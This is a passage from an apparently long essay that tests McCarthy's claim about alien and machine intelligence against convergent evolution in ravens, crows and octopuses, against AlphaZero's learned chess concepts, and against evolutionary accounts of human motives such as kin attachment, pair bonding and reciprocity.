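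The formal theorems don't apply to Vafa and colleagues' test, which compares a network with a law of physics, not with another network. The informal principle does apply, and it is consistent with the network's failure. Newton's law covers tides and falling apples as well as orbits, so a system that had to predict all of them would face a harder task and have fewer ways to succeed. A system that only has to predict orbits can use either Kepler's method or Newton's. By McCarthy's standard, Liu and colleagues' two networks also faced different problems, because they had different information. A Martian astronomer with an excellent memory for the planets' past positions might have had less need to discover gravity.

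## Independent origins: crows, octopuses and self-taught chess programs

A similarity between human and machine thinking supports McCarthy's claim only if the machine did not get it from people. Most of the artificial systems discussed so far would fail this test, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and image networks learn from photographs that people took and labelled. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) pointed out that earlier researchers had found human categories in image networks and sentence structure in language models, but that all of those networks had learned from human data.

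A language model's likeness to humans is therefore weak evidence for McCarthy's claim, but its differences can be more informative. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by a two-path method that schoolbooks don't teach, so it probably didn't copy the method from anyone.

Animals don't learn from human writing, but they can resemble each other by descent. Humans and chimpanzees have similar hands because they inherited them from a common ancestor, not through convergence. A better test of convergence compares lineages that separated before either had the ability being studied. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizardlike animal that lived about 320 million years ago, so a crow and an ape make a much better pair than a chimpanzee and a human.

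### Ravens that save a tool for later

Great apes can choose a tool and keep it overnight for a task the next day. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens similar problems in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. Researchers already knew that other members of the crow family plan which food to store, but sceptics attributed this to a special adaptation for hiding food. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so success at these tasks would be harder to explain that way.

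Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, a bird learned in five trials that a stone of a certain size opened a box of food, and then found that other objects did not. The next day it saw the full box but had no stone. The researchers took the box away, and an hour later, in a different place, they offered the bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the bird had chosen. The bartering task was much the same, except that the bird had learned over 35 trials to trade a token to a person for food.

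The researchers then lengthened the delay to 17 hours. In two further experiments they added food to the tray, but the bird could get better food by waiting.

| Experiment | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Reward nearer in time and place, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

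When the tray held food but no stone or token, the birds took the food every time. Kabadayi and Osvath emphasized each bird's first trial, because the bird could not yet have learned from the consequences of its choice. All eight first choices were correct. With four objects on the tray, guessing would produce that result about once in 65,000 attempts. The ravens did at least as well as apes on the tool task and better than orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees at bartering.

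The birds were clearly not guessing, but it is less clear that they were planning. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected in 2017 that the stone and the token had already earned the birds food, while the other objects never had. A raven that prefers objects associated with food would choose correctly on its first trial without planning. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a learner that works only by association, and it reproduced the main results for both ravens and apes.

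Kabadayi and Osvath designed their last experiment to meet an objection of this kind. If the stone were merely attractive in itself, the birds should have chosen it equally often whether the reward was near or far, but they chose it more often when the reward was near. However, in that experiment the birds had walked past the box or the person just before choosing, and seeing either one could have briefly made the matching object more attractive.

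In a stronger test, the animal chooses among several objects that have all been useful before, but only one will be useful next. Markus Boeckle and colleagues ran such a test with New Caledonian crows in 2020. The crows saw a box, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the box ten minutes after that. They picked the right tool for the coming task over tools that had worked on other occasions. A preference for whichever object had earlier brought the most reward can't explain this, though the recent sight of the box may still have guided them.

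The dispute also matters for convergence. Snails and bees learn by association too, so birds and mammals may well have inherited that ability from their common ancestor. If association explains the results in both ravens and apes, their similar performance on these tasks comes from shared descent and isn't evidence that planning evolved twice.

### Cells that respond to a number

Recordings from single brain cells let researchers compare two species at Marr's middle level, the level of procedures and representations. In 2002 Andreas Nieder, David Freedman and Earl Miller trained monkeys to look at a display of one to five items, wait, and judge whether the next display had the same number. Many cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex fired most for a particular number of items. A cell that fired most for three items fired less for two or four, and even less for one or five.

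In 2015, Helen Ditz and Nieder gave crows a similar task and recorded from a part of the forebrain that seems to work like the prefrontal cortex. They found the same kind of cell. In both species, the cells' responses fit a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios are equally far apart. For example, a cell that prefers two items should respond about as strongly to one item as to four. Four and five are closer together on this scale than one and two, and the animals also find them harder to tell apart.

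This similarity is more specific than success on the same task. A crow could have kept track of number with cells that fire faster the more items there are, and then no cell would have had a preferred number. Training can't account for the cells that do have preferred numbers, because Nieder's group later found them in crows that had never learned a number task.

There are two reasons not to read too much into it. First, fish and newly hatched chicks can also distinguish small numbers of things, so a rough sense of number may be older than the split between birds and mammals. Second, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that number-tuned units appear in an artificial image network whose weights are still random. A certain kind of layered network therefore produces such units almost automatically. That fits Minsky's argument that searches find the simplest ideas first, but it also means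 that the cells could recur even where an animal doesn't need them to solve its problems.

### Similar wiring from different cells

Biologists have long disagreed about whether the crow's forebrain evolved independently of the monkey's. The mammalian neocortex is a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, and for the first half of the twentieth century anatomists thought much of bird behaviour was reflex. Harvey Karten began tracing the connections in these clusters in the 1960s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). He found that one region, the dorsal ventricular ridge, had circuits much like those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the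 ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have.

Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 brought new evidence to this dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues followed the growth of one brain circuit in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

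The researchers labelled the neurons that formed on different days in chick embryos and compared their order with the known order in mice. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse other groups form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse do the combining, while the last to form at the same level of the chick's brain take no part in the sensory circuit. The circuits also develop in different places, since the chick's ridge grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly becomes the amygdala and an area that handles smell. Geckos have two versions of the circuit, one that develops in the mouse's order and one that develops in the chick's.

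Excitatory neurons, which carry signals forward, mature into different types in chicks and mice, but inhibitory neurons, which damp the signals, are very similar in both. In a second study, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues also found similar circuits made of different neurons. In a third, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found that chickens, mice and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop.

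Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved the circuit separately, but using some inherited components. Specialists disagree about how to describe this. According to Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches thinks the results show that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thinks they are closer to Karten's view. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also assume that an inherited circuit would still grow from the same part of the embryo. If evolution can change where an inherited circuit starts growing, the case for separate origins is weaker.

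The circuit is good evidence that brains facing similar sensory problems arrive at similar wiring, and a mathematical model by the same team also suggests that similar functional constraints shaped it in both groups. The circuit explains less about intelligence, because chicks, mice and geckos all have it and none is known for planning. Something else must distinguish a raven from a chicken, perhaps the number of neurons or connections that these studies did not examine.

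### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms, and its brain is arranged quite differently from any vertebrate's.

In the best-known stories about octopuses, they escape from aquarium tanks, unscrew jars and carry shells as shields. These stories are suggestive, but they don't show how many other octopuses failed or how much the animal found by trial and error. There are fewer controlled experiments. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red or a white ball, and let untrained ones watch. The watchers then tended to attack the same colour ball as the trained octopuses had, and they learned this faster. Critics were surprised that such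 a solitary animal would learn by watching others.

The nearest equivalent to the ravens' self-control test used cuttlefish, which are close relatives of octopuses. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues offered six cuttlefish a choice between a piece of prawn now and a live shrimp later. The cuttlefish waited between 50 and 130 seconds for the shrimp, and took the prawn when they could not get the shrimp. But they could see the shrimp while they waited, whereas the ravens had to act for a reward that was out of sight.

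Memory also seems to work in a partly similar way in octopuses and mammals. Binyamin Hochner's group in Jerusalem found that repeated stimulation strengthens connections in the octopus's vertical lobe, which it needs for long-term memory. The same happens in the hippocampus, which mammals need for memory. But octopuses and mammals both inherited neurons with adjustable connections, so the resemblance did not arise wholly independently.

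In the 1950s and 1960s the zoologist Martin Wells trained octopuses to tell objects apart by touch alone. They could distinguish a smooth cylinder from a grooved one, and a lightly grooved one from a heavily grooved one. They could not learn to tell whether the grooves ran lengthways or round the cylinder, or to tell a heavy object from a light one. Wells thought the parts of the brain that learn don't receive detailed information about how the arms are bent. A person with a few joints in each arm can work out an object's shape from the position of the fingers. The same calculation would be enormous for eight arms that can bend anywhere, and the octopus apparently doesn't do it. Even without a concept of shape by touch, it solves many of the same problems as a fish or a crab-eating bird.

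Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain among vertebrates, and called the range outside vertebrates "a wild west". Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggested that octopuses could reveal which constraints apply to every intelligent animal. Too few experiments have tested octopuses and vertebrates on the same task for researchers to identify those constraints.

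### Human ideas in a program that never saw a human game

A chess program can have no ancestry in common with humans. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that disproved McCarthy's guess about alpha-beta, began with random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's likely result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead, and training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search ranked highly and the actual results of the games.

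McGrath and colleagues tested whether this network had come to represent the ideas that human players use. They needed an exact definition of each idea, so they took some from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for such things as the safety of the king, and wrote another 116 themselves. They computed these values for positions from 100,000 recorded games. For each idea they then looked for a weighted sum of the activity in one layer that predicted its value:

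*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*,

where *z* is the layer's activity and *w* and *b* are fitted to a set of positions. Such a formula is called a linear probe. They scored it on new positions by

*r*² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They repeated the test for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points during its million training steps. To check that the trained network contributed to the score, they ran the same test on the raw board and on the untrained network.

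Many human ideas could be read out in this way. An earlier version of the paper, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), gives an *r*² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score from the tenth block onwards, after the network had trained for 64,000 steps. The network also encoded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The designers had left looking ahead to the search procedure, but the network had learned this small part of it on its own.

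The ideas arrived in a fairly definite order. To see which ones mattered to the program's judgement, the researchers predicted its estimate of the result from a handful of them at each stage:

- **2,000 steps:** the value of the pieces on the board, and control of space, begin to affect the estimate.
- **8,000 steps:** king safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces begin to count, but only slightly.
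- **10,000 to 30,000 steps:** the network learns most of what it will learn about the value of pieces.
- **25,000 to 60,000 steps:** it adopts standard openings.
- **About 32,000 steps:** probes for many ideas improve sharply, and king safety, threats and mobility become important.
- **128,000 steps:** the relative values of the pieces are close to those in textbooks.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between versions of the program from different stages of training before he saw these results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 steps in all 100 games. Kramnik thought it won because it understood what pieces were worth. The version from 64,000 steps then beat the 32,000-step version in 79 games out of 100, mainly because it was better at judging when a king was in danger. Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces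 first.

The program's choice of openings developed less like that of humans, narrowing during training while human openings became more varied over time. The program started with no preference among the 20 possible first moves, and by the end its choices were about as varied as an even spread over seven. Nearly all recorded human games before 1800 began with the king's pawn, but by the end of the twentieth century top players' choices were as varied as an even spread over about four moves. McGrath and colleagues warn that the human records come from fairly expert players, while the program's history includes games it played as a beginner.

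Chance also affected which moves AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two good third moves that experts consider about equal. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times by the same method, starting from different random weights. Two of the resulting networks gave one move a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two favoured the alternative nearly as strongly. These preferences are accidental features of a very strong player's intellect, much like the frequencies that units settle on in modular addition.

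A probe shows that an idea can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it, since the probe may have found something that only correlates with the idea. Probes for human ideas also cannot find any other kind. Even among human ideas, the probes read some badly, especially ones about pawns. As AlphaZero became stronger, its representation of threats first grew closer to Stockfish's and later moved away again. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a similar drift from layer to layer in another chess network. Early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent.

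### Chess ideas that humans had missed

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) went looking for the ideas that a list of human ones would leave out. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they treated an idea as a direction in the network's activity, and found candidates by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. Let *z*⁺ be the activity at a given point in the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activity at the same point in a rejected one. They looked for the list of weights *v* with the smallest total size such that

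*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every point. Such a *v* picks out something that the preferred plan has more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

This gave a great many candidate ideas, most of them useless. To test each one, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept an idea only if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

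One of the survivors involves a queen sacrifice. A grandmaster who saw the position moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. The sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance.

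Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test without being told what the ideas were. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
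| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 ideas tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report the average gain as statistically significant, but the evidence is thin. If the players had learned nothing and each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5.5 per cent of the time. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, so the players may have improved partly because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely in such experienced players, and they call the study a proof of concept.

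The grandmasters recognised most of the ideas in AlphaZero's play, such as provoking a weakness or giving up material for a later advantage. They were surprised by how it combined these ideas and by the positions in which it used them. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero gives less weight to material. People also play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero trained to play as well as possible. This difference in aims may have shaped what each learned about chess.

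The study can't show whether humans could understand all of AlphaZero's ideas. The researchers kept only the ones they could teach to a weaker version of the program, so they would have discarded any idea too complicated to pass on.

### How much of this would carry over to Mars

AlphaZero's textbook piece values are the clearest case here of a problem shaping a concept. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares, a rook 14, a bishop 13 and a knight 8, so any player who knows the rules and wants to win, even a Martian, has reason to value the queen most. But people made those rules, and AlphaZero's designers gave it more than the rules. The network receives the board as a grid, with a separate layer for each kind of piece. It never had to discover that the world contains pieces, so it doesn't test Minsky's claim that any mind would need the idea of a thing. Its designers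 also built in search, so it didn't discover that good play requires it.

Ravens and octopuses did have to find the objects in their world for themselves, but they share a planet with humans. Like humans, they live among solid things that stay where they are left, prey that hides, and food that is plentiful one day and scarce the next. Much of this would be true on any planet with a solid surface. An intelligence living in the clouds of a gas giant, however, might have few separate objects to count, so number-tuned cells would be much less useful to it. How much a Martian resembled humans would therefore depend on how it lived.

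The choice of animals also biases the evidence. Researchers study ravens, apes and octopuses because their behaviour looks clever to people, and test them on tasks that people find natural. Lineages that solve their problems in unfamiliar ways are rarely compared. Including monkeys helps correct this bias. They are much more closely related to apes than ravens are, and they have similar brains to apes and live in a similar world, but according to Kabadayi and Osvath they don't solve the planning tasks that apes and ravens do. Monkeys have still flourished for tens of millions of years. If apes and ravens do plan, it must be because they share some problem that most monkeys don't have, and nobody has established what that problem is.

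## Which human motives are accidents of evolution

The only reason McCarthy gave in *Notes on Intelligence in the Universe* for expecting alien motives to differ was that many human motives are unrelated to survival in a technological culture. He did not say how people came to have such motives. Evolutionary biology offers an explanation, but it makes some look much less accidental than others.

### Wants that stood in for offspring

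Natural selection spreads traits that led an animal's ancestors to leave more descendants. But no animal could plan its life around its number of great-grandchildren, because no animal can calculate how a meal or a quarrel will affect that number. Animals inherit wants for things that usually went along with reproduction in the past. These wants are proxies for reproduction, and they can persist after the things wanted no longer go along with it.

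The taste for sugar is a simple example. To a primate living on wild plants, sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit, which was full of energy and seldom plentiful, so it made sense to eat as much as possible. People still have this appetite in cities where sugar is cheap, and it now damages their health. Diets changed within a few generations, too fast for selection to catch up.

Attachment to kin also relies on a proxy. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

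*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so help that costs one offspring pays if it gives a brother or sister more than two. People cannot inspect each other's genes, so they rely on signs such as having grown up together. These signs can mislead. Parents love adopted children, and unrelated children who grew up together in the communal nurseries of Israeli kibbutzim rarely married each other.

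Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, similarly traces anger and jealousy to the threat of losing status, and with it the chance of a desirable mate. He traces disgust to the danger of eating something toxic. He argues that most human social emotions concern courtship, sex, status and raising children. Because a robot has no genes to pass on, he expects it to lack these emotions.

Moss therefore agrees with McCarthy about motives but draws the opposite conclusion about intellect. He thinks emotions shape human reasoning so thoroughly that robot intelligence will be nothing like it. In one example, a robot watching over a playground warns a running child that she might get hurt, whereas a mother weighs the risk of a fall against the fun and value of play. But the robot has been given only the goal of safety, and a human guard given only that goal might say the same thing. The robot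 and the mother face different problems, so McCarthy's claim does not predict that they will think alike.

### Three meanings of "accidental"

This history alone doesn't make a motive accidental, because natural selection also produced human memory and reasoning. If everything that evolved were an accident, the human intellect would be one too. A motive can be accidental in at least three senses:

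- It may depend on ancestry. Humans descend from mammals, which nurse their young. A female octopus dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so an intelligent species descended from octopuses might have no maternal love.
- It may depend on a past environment, as the craving for sugar does.
- It may be one of several workable arrangements. Some mammals form lasting bonds with their mates, but most reproduce perfectly well without them.

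A motive can be accidental in one of these senses and not in another. Maternal love depends on ancestry, but a species with helpless babies needs something that makes adults feed them. McCarthy's 1977 reason concerns past environments, but his claim about machines needs more, because a motive is dispensable only if a system can solve its problems with a different motive or none. The best evidence would come from animals that have similar intellects but want different things.

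### Bonobos and chimpanzees

Bonobos and chimpanzees are natural to compare because their last common ancestor lived only one or two million years ago. Bonobos have a reputation for peace and chimpanzees for war.

Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) measured cognition directly in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*. They gave 16 tasks to 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees, all orphaned by the illegal bushmeat trade and living in African sanctuaries. The table gives the average percentage of correct trials.

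| Tasks | Chimpanzee females | Chimpanzee males | Bonobo females | Bonobo males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 69 | 73 | 71 | 67 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 64 | 66 |
| Tools and causality | 66 | 65 | 57 | 48 |
| Learning by watching | 16 | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Communication | 58 | 56 | 59 | 46 |
| Theory of mind | 40 | 41 | 51 | 54 |

The species differed significantly on only two of the six groups of tasks. Chimpanzees, which use many tools in the wild, did better on tools and causality. Bonobos did better on theory of mind, which here meant following a person's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. Both differences remained when the researchers compared the bonobos with 34 chimpanzees of similar age and sex.

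Even these differences may have causes other than ability. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* found that bonobos make more eye contact than chimpanzees, and suggests that the two species may differ in what they attend to and what they feel like doing. An ape that likes looking at faces will probably score well on a gaze-following test. Some captive bonobos have also used tools as well as chimpanzees or better.

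Bonobos and chimpanzees differ in their motives, but less than their reputations suggest. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 12 male bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 male chimpanzees in Tanzania. Aggressive acts involving these males were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos, and physical attacks were 3 times as frequent. But chimpanzees sometimes kill infants and adults, and nobody has confirmed a killing by bonobos. Male chimpanzees also attacked females more often than male bonobos did, and they had allies in 13.2 per cent of their attacks, compared with 1 per cent for bonobos.

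Mouginot and colleagues offer an explanation from game theory. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals compete for a prize of value *V*, and the loser of a fight suffers harm *C*. When *C* is greater than *V*, the population settles into a pattern where animals choose to fight in a fraction *V*/*C* of contests. If *V* is 2, they choose to fight in half of contests when *C* is 4, and in a fifth when *C* is 10. A chimpanzee that starts a fight may face several opponents, so it risks more harm. Chimpanzees could therefore be just as inclined to fight as bonobos and still fight less often, which makes a count of attacks a poor measure of motive.

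Zoos remove some of these complications, since both species get regular food and face no predators. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups. It found no overall difference in aggression, but female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, and groups of the same species varied widely. Brian Hare, who had proposed that bonobos evolved through selection against aggression, had already conceded to The New York Times (2024) that parts of this hypothesis "clearly need refinement". He maintained that the absence of killing among bonobos is an important difference.

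Bonobos and chimpanzees also seem to treat strangers differently. In *Bonobos Share with Strangers*, bonobos that could have kept a pile of food to themselves opened a door to share it, and they preferred to let in a stranger over a member of their own group. Wild chimpanzees rapidly retreat from strangers unless the strangers are outnumbered three to one. But this compares captive bonobos with wild chimpanzees. *Drivers of Dyadic Cofeeding Tolerance in Pan* compared captive animals of both species and found no consistent difference in how readily two of them would feed side by side. Better evidence comes from *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023), which observed wild bonobos grooming, supporting and giving food to members of other groups. Chimpanzees share food only within their own group, according to Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with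 unrelated members of other groups*.

Chimpanzees and bonobos get broadly similar scores on cognitive tests but differ in how they treat outsiders and in which sex attacks the other. This supports McCarthy's claim, but only over a narrow range of motives, since both species want food, sex and rank. A Martian's motives might differ from a human's far more than a bonobo's do from a chimpanzee's.

### Changing one motive in voles

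Experiments on voles come closer to changing a motive while leaving the rest of the animal alone. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with their mates, and closely related meadow voles usually do not. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole gene for a receptor for the hormone vasopressin into the brains of male meadow voles. They targeted the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward.

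Each male then spent 24 hours with a female, followed by three hours in which he could visit either her or an unfamiliar female. All 11 males with extra receptors in the right place spent more time huddling with their partner than with the unfamiliar female. Only 12 of the 20 control animals did, about the number expected by chance. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor abolished the preference, as it does in prairie voles. Lim and colleagues concluded that the new receptors had connected to a reward circuit that meadow voles already had.

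Fewer than 5 per cent of mammal species are monogamous, and both kinds of vole thrive, so the bond between mates is one workable arrangement among several. But the experiment did not measure the voles' general cognition, so it can't show that their intellect stayed the same. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the same receptor affects memory for individuals, and a vole can hardly prefer a partner it does not recognise. Mice without the receptor are poor at telling other mice apart, and rats with extra receptors remember individuals for longer.

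Later work on a related hormone, oxytocin, made the link between genes and motives look less simple. Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor prevent prairie voles from bonding, so researchers had thought the receptor was essential. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, bred three lines of voles with no working receptor. After a week together, these voles preferred their partners as normal voles did. They also cared for their pups, although fewer of the pups born to mothers without the receptor survived to weaning. One possible explanation is that the brain can compensate for a missing receptor as it develops, but not when the receptor is suddenly blocked in adulthood.

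The oxytocin receptor still makes a difference. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that normal females preferred their partner after six hours and normal males after five days, but voles without the receptor showed no preference by then. Once bonded, females without it were friendlier to strange males, so preferring a partner and rejecting strangers are partly separate motives. The timing is uncertain, because *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports that females without the receptor did prefer their partner after six hours. Friendship seems to depend on the receptor more than mating does. Females without it struggle to make friends with other females and quickly lose track of them in a group, according to The Transmitter's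 *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*.

These oxytocin studies show that evolution can change an attachment without rebuilding the brain, and that much the same attachment can arise in more than one way. They measured social behaviour and, in some cases, brain activity, but not problem solving, so it remains untested whether voles that bond differently also think differently.

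### Tame foxes that follow a pointing finger

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness by mating those friendliest to people. The foxes became tame within a few generations, and *Being a Dog* reports that their stress hormone cortisol fell drastically. The first foxes came from Canadian farm stock, so they were not fully wild.

Hare and his colleagues tested one cognitive skill in foxes that had been bred for tameness for 45 years. They hid food and gave kits clues to its location, such as pointing. The tame kits used these gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness. The breeders had never selected foxes for understanding gestures, but when they changed a motive, performance on a cognitive test changed too.

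This looks like evidence against a clean split between intellect and motive. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes an interpretation that preserves more of the split, in which the ancestors of dogs could already solve social problems but were too frightened of people, or too uninterested in them, to use the skill. A frightened fox watches the person instead of the finger. On this view, the breeders removed an obstacle rather than creating a new ability. The test can't settle the matter because it measures how a fox responds to a gesture, not how a calmer fox from the other line would have responded.

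Evidence from other domesticated animals suggests that breeding for tameness leaves many abilities and motives unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of animals farmed for fur, reports that domestication has changed cognitive capacities only marginally. It also describes an experiment on red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens. Birds bred to be less afraid of humans became calmer and explored less, but they wanted to perch and bathe in dust as much as before. Breeding had changed how easily fear controlled their behavior, which is part of their motivational structure, but not these wants.

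### When returning favours pays

Pair bonds and a taste for sugar are fairly easy for McCarthy to explain as accidents of evolution. Gratitude, guilt and indignation are harder, because they may solve a problem that any group of intelligent beings would face. If so, his argument about intellect also applies to them, and Martians should have similar motives.

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favour helping an unrelated individual. Suppose a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning with him. If the favour is never returned, the rescuer takes a risk and gains nothing. But if each man will some day need the other, and they rescue each other, each faces a one-in-twenty risk twice, or about one in ten, instead of one in two. Trivers called this reciprocal altruism. A man could, however,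 accept the rescue and then refuse to help when his turn came.

The prisoner's dilemma puts this temptation into numbers. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another. One player is a reciprocator, who cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. The other player might do one of three things:

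- Always cooperate, which earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − *w*) on average.
- Always defect, which earns 5 once and then 1 a round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
- Defect and cooperate by turns, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²).

| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
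| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Cooperation is at least as good as both alternatives once *w* reaches two-thirds, which means an average of three rounds. With fewer rounds on average, exploiting a reciprocator does better than cooperating.

Even frequent meetings do not guarantee that reciprocity will arise. At *w* = 0.9, a reciprocator who meets a constant defector earns 9 points, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. A lone reciprocator in a population of defectors therefore does slightly worse than everyone else. Reciprocators do better only when more than one in 17 of their partners are also reciprocators. A population of reciprocators and a population of defectors are both stable, so the same problem has at least two lasting outcomes, and which one occurs may depend on history.

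Trivers thought that human emotions evolved partly to regulate these exchanges. Gratitude makes people return favours, anger makes them punish cheats, and guilt makes a cheat put things right before the partner gives up. Guilt and forgiveness matter because people make mistakes. If two reciprocators copy each other's last move and one defects by accident, they start taking turns defecting. They then each average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until one apologises or lets an offence pass.

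Evidence of reciprocity in bonobos is mixed. Surbeck said in Popular Science's *Wild bonobos show surprising signs of cooperation between groups* that bonobos prefer to deal with outsiders who are more likely to return a favour. But the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* finds little support for reciprocity as the explanation of their food sharing.

### Emotions as commitments

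Reciprocity cannot explain why people are honest with strangers they will never meet again, or why they take revenge when it leaves them worse off. The economist Robert Frank addressed both in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. He imagined a thief who wants a man's $200 briefcase and knows that going to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. If the owner cares only about money, he will not prosecute, so the thief can safely take the briefcase. If the owner is known to fly into a rage over theft, the thief will leave it alone. Acting on his temper would cost the owner money, but he seldom has to because his temper deters thieves.

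Guilt can help in a similar way in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Let *h* be the share of people whom guilt keeps from defecting. If everyone meets partners at random, honest people average 3*h* points and cheats average 1 + 4*h*, so cheats always do better. But if honest people can recognise and choose one another, they get 3 points each, while the cheats are left with one another and get 1. Honest people do better only if others can see their honesty and cheats cannot easily fake it. Frank thought that blushes, tone of voice and facial expressions partly serve to show who is honest. He did not expect cheats to disappear, because when nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to check.

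Trivers and Frank make a good case that some social motives are not just evolutionary leftovers, since people in technological cultures still need partners they can trust. A Martian species that evolved in groups of rough equals, who met often and could not read one another's minds, would have had the same need and might well have developed something like indignation.

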